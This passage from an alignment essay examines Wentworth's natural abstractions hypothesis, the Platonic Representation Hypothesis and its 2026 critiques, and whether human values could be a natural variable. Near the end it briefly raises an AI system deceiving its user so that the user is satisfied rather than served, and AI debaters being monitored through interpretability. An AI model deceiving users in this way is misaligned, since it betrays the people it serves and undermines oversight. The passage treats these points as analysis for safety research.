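Closure helps with stability because learning more about the microstate doesn't improve forecasts of a closed variable. Closure doesn't guarantee that the system will keep using the variable, or that the system's other concepts will stay the same. In the three-state chain whose coarse process had infinitely many causal states, a learner that gained access to the full state would need only two causal states.

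The assumption about search could also fail, even if concepts converge. A commenter on the proposal gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose shortcuts for judging who is winning would be useless for the goal of keeping as many pawns as possible. Wentworth answered a similar objection by arguing that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, straight-line distance is a useful guide for finding a path between any two points. Natural abstractions could be shortcuts of this kind, but nobody has shown that advanced AI systems will rely mostly on general shortcuts.

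### Is any abstraction privileged?

On a pessimistic reading, the conflicts between criteria show that no abstraction is privileged. If the criteria pick out different abstractions even for the slow-switching chain, which has only three states with known probabilities, we have little reason to expect an AI system and a person to agree on a concept like fairness.

Stakenborg (2026), in *An Ontology of Representations*, makes a philosophical case for this view, arguing that even describing an ideal gas requires choices that microphysics doesn't settle. To calculate the gas's entropy, a physicist has to divide a continuous range of positions and velocities into cells, and classical mechanics doesn't fix their size. Theories for different scales also don't fit together smoothly, so more data may produce a patchwork of concepts instead of a single scheme. Training data also come from human instruments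 and reflect human interests. Stakenborg accepts that current models converge, but thinks they converge on "the statistical signature of the human-scale world", which doesn't guarantee that systems trained differently would do the same.

The point about data is the most important one for alignment. The entropy example is weaker because, for a fixed number of molecules, changing the cell size adds the same constant to the entropy of every macrostate. Temperature depends on how entropy changes with energy, so it doesn't change. Observers have to choose the parts, the time step and what to predict, but a criterion gives the same answer to all observers who make the same choices.

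Wentworth responds to this kind of scepticism by arguing that chaos leaves only conserved quantities useful for predicting a gas, whoever is observing it. The 2023 plan quotes the researcher Nate Soares, who argues that only an observer with nearly perfect knowledge and enormous computing power could do better, so humans and superintelligences are in the same position. This explains well why very different minds would use a gas's energy. It is less clear that the argument extends to concepts like fairness, since human societies are far from equilibrium.

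A commenter on Stakenborg's essay offered experimental evidence that shared data is not the whole explanation. The commenter had trained models on data about which items occur close together in time. One model memorised its training text with 97% accuracy but learned nothing that transferred. When the text was too large to memorise, accuracy was 43%, but the model's concepts also applied to novels it had not seen. The method also worked on gene expression data, where a score rose from 0.53, close to chance, to 0.90. These results suggest that pressure to compress affects which concepts a model learns, but they don't show that two different learners would arrive at the same ones.

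The pessimistic reading is also too strong a conclusion to draw from the conflicts. The criteria are definitions, and definitions can conflict even if all real learners converge on abstractions that fit the same one.

### Shared pressures

A second reading is that each criterion solves a different problem. A learner that has to predict everything needs the causal states. A learner with little memory has to merge some of them, as the information bottleneck does. An agent that acts on the world needs variables whose settings have reliable effects, and agents that communicate need variables that others can also identify. On this view, minds will share abstractions to the extent that they have the same tasks and constraints.

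This view fits the two-flip chain, where causal states and effective information (EI) gave different results mostly because they favored different kinds of prediction. It also explains why human agreement on abstractions may be a poor guide to the ones AI systems use. In his 2025 update, Wentworth asks why almost all technical diagrams, from circuits to dependency graphs, share the same basic format. A commenter suggested that people can't keep track of many interacting causes, so they draw diagrams only where a few are enough. For example, nobody draws one to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C. An AI system with a much larger working memory might handle such cases using variables that no human has a concept for.

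The pressures to predict and to control may overlap more than the criteria suggest. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth argues that an agent can affect distant things only through information that reaches them, and that the same information helps predict them. If so, prediction and control would favour the same variables at long range. But those variables can still depend on where the observer is. The interviewer imagined a house with one antenna beaming out *The Simpsons* and another beaming out the residents' heart rates in a different direction, and Wentworth agreed that the natural abstractions would differ by direction. A language model trained on human writing receives much the same signals as people do, but a system trained on simulated proteins may not.

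### How much different models share

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that increasingly capable neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality. In one test, they compared a vision model with a language model using captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the k most similar pictures according to the vision model, and the k captions most similar to its own according to the language model. The two sets overlapped more as models became more capable.

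*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways that comparisons of networks' representations can mislead. First, some measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole pattern of similarities, and the score they give by chance rises with the width of the network. The chance overlap between lists of k nearest neighbours doesn't depend on width. It is k/(n − 1) for n inputs, or 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,001 inputs. Second, researchers tend to report the best match between any two layers. Two models with 40 layers each have 1,600 pairs of layers, so some will match well by luck.

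To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model so that any remaining similarity was accidental, and repeated the comparison. After this calibration, the trend towards global similarity largely disappeared. The models still agreed on which inputs were neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that this doesn't settle the question. For the LLaMA-1 language models, calibration changed the trend of CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. They trace the drop to taking the best match over layers, because the chance level of that step also rises with the number of dimensions the models use. When they compared fixed layers instead, using the original study's preprocessing, the trend kept its sign. Global convergence is therefore still an open question.

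Differences between similarity measures also explain why researchers reach opposite conclusions about the same models. Two models that agree on all distances between inputs must also agree on the order of those distances, and therefore on every input's neighbours, but models can agree on neighbours without agreeing on distances or their order. Another measure compares spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all the inputs. About 88% of the links that models shared were between nearest neighbours, so this measure mostly repeats the local result, even though it seems to test global structure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also notes that local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

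Shared neighbours would help researchers recognise a concept in a new model, but would be less useful for specifying a goal, because trade-offs depend on how much better one outcome is than another.

Similarity may also have causes other than learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports an average CKA similarity of 0.864 for untrained networks and 0.612 for trained ones. Much of the similarity therefore comes from the architecture, and training made the models less alike by this measure. The trained models also agreed more in how they represented inputs than in how they reasoned. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that similarity depends on the test data as well as the models, and that researchers don't agree on what the models are supposed to converge to.

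There is still little evidence on the role of pressures. Shi and colleagues prove that, in a simple mathematical model, two learners with different contrastive objectives (training to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones) learn the same order of distances but not the same distances. This supports the idea that the objective determines what learners share, but several of the theory's predictions failed on trained networks that didn't meet its assumptions. Control has been studied even less. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that most work has covered static images and language, and that convergence in models that predict the effects of actions remains largely unexplored.

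Finally, similar structure doesn't establish what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem from philosophy, in which an internal state that responds to horses and also to cows on dark nights could represent either "horse" or "horse or cow in the dark". The similar worry for alignment is that a concept might respond both to good outcomes and to outcomes that only look good. That concept would be a dangerous goal even if two models shared it perfectly.

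### Relying on several criteria at once

A cautious plan could use only variables that satisfy several criteria. Such variables exist, as the eight-state chain showed. The position and orientation of a solid object are a more familiar example. Wentworth points out that six numbers give both for a water bottle, despite its enormous number of atoms. Variables like these may be enough for goals such as moving the bottle without spilling it.

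An alignment plan needs a variable that people can find, that behaves predictably under every action the system can take, and whose worst errors are small. The criteria have to test for these properties. Counting how many criteria a variable passes isn't enough, because in the Ehrenfest gas the odd-even label did well on several and was still useless as a description of the gas.

The 2023 plan gives mutual information as an example of a formal concept that remains reliable against an adversary. Suppose engineers want a device whose radio emissions reveal nothing about its internal signals. If they only make the correlation between the two zero, an adversary can still extract information from more complicated statistics, whereas zero mutual information ensures that no analysis of the emissions can reveal anything about the signals. This shows that robust definitions are possible, but mutual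 information is a mathematical quantity, and alignment also needs definitions of things like consent and harm.

### Human values as a coarse variable

On AXRP, Wentworth argues that people care about objects such as trees and windows, not quantum fields, so human values must take the variables in people's own world models as inputs. If those variables are natural, there are far fewer possible values to consider, but the values themselves need not be natural. Ten yes-or-no features describe 1,024 situations, which can be sorted into acceptable and unacceptable in 2¹⁰²⁴ ways. None of the criteria identifies the one people would choose.

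Human values fit the individual criteria poorly. To be a natural latent across groups of people, they would have to be readable from any one group and account for everything the groups have in common. The first condition is hard to meet because people disagree and describe their own preferences badly. Wentworth, for example, doubts that people who name kale salad as their favourite food enjoy it most. Values fail the second condition because groups also share languages, technology and anatomy. Values could be at most one component of such a latent, and researchers would need some other way to separate them from the rest.

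Prediction is a more promising criterion, because a system that predicts human behaviour well has to track whatever people's values contribute to it. But it could do this without separating values from habits and mistakes. What people would want after long reflection may hardly affect their behaviour today, so training on prediction may do little to make a system represent it. EI doesn't help either, because measuring it would require setting a society's values at random, which no experimenter can do.

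A commenter on the 2025 update argued that concepts such as love and humour depend on the architecture of the human mind and may not be natural for an AI system. The commenter added that the way human values change as people learn and reflect also depends on that architecture, so even a perfect copy of today's concepts might generalise wrongly. Wentworth partly anticipated this in the original proposal, guessing that the user's intention would be easier than human values to express in an AI system's concepts. That seems right, since many parts of a conversation reveal what a user intends. But in ordinary conversations, "what the user intends" and "what will satisfy the user" lead to nearly the same predictions. The predictions differ when the system can deceive the user, which is when the choice between the two concepts matters most.

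### When the theorem doesn't apply

The translation theorem assumes that both observers make the same predictions, which a superhuman AI system would almost by definition violate. Wentworth and Lorell require agreement on only some observations, so the theorem could still apply where people already predict about as well as anyone can, but that probably does not include complex social situations.

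When an assumption fails, the concepts may still match, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. For example, two forecasters who both trust the first weather station use the same variable, even though the two noisy reports have no exact natural latent. The plan can also fail even when the theorem applies, because the translation may be too hard to compute.

Evidence against the hypothesis itself would have to come from learners, such as capable systems that learned from the same data and predict equally well but organise the world in ways that no one can translate. One failed probe would not show this, since the concept could be present in a form the probe can't detect.

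Wentworth argues that a failure of the hypothesis would damage many other alignment plans because they also rely on interpretability. A commenter replied that some would fail more gradually. In debate, where two AI systems argue in front of a judge, a debater could use even crude interpretability tools to show that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens. Retargeting the search can't use such partial information because it has to locate the right concept before it can work.
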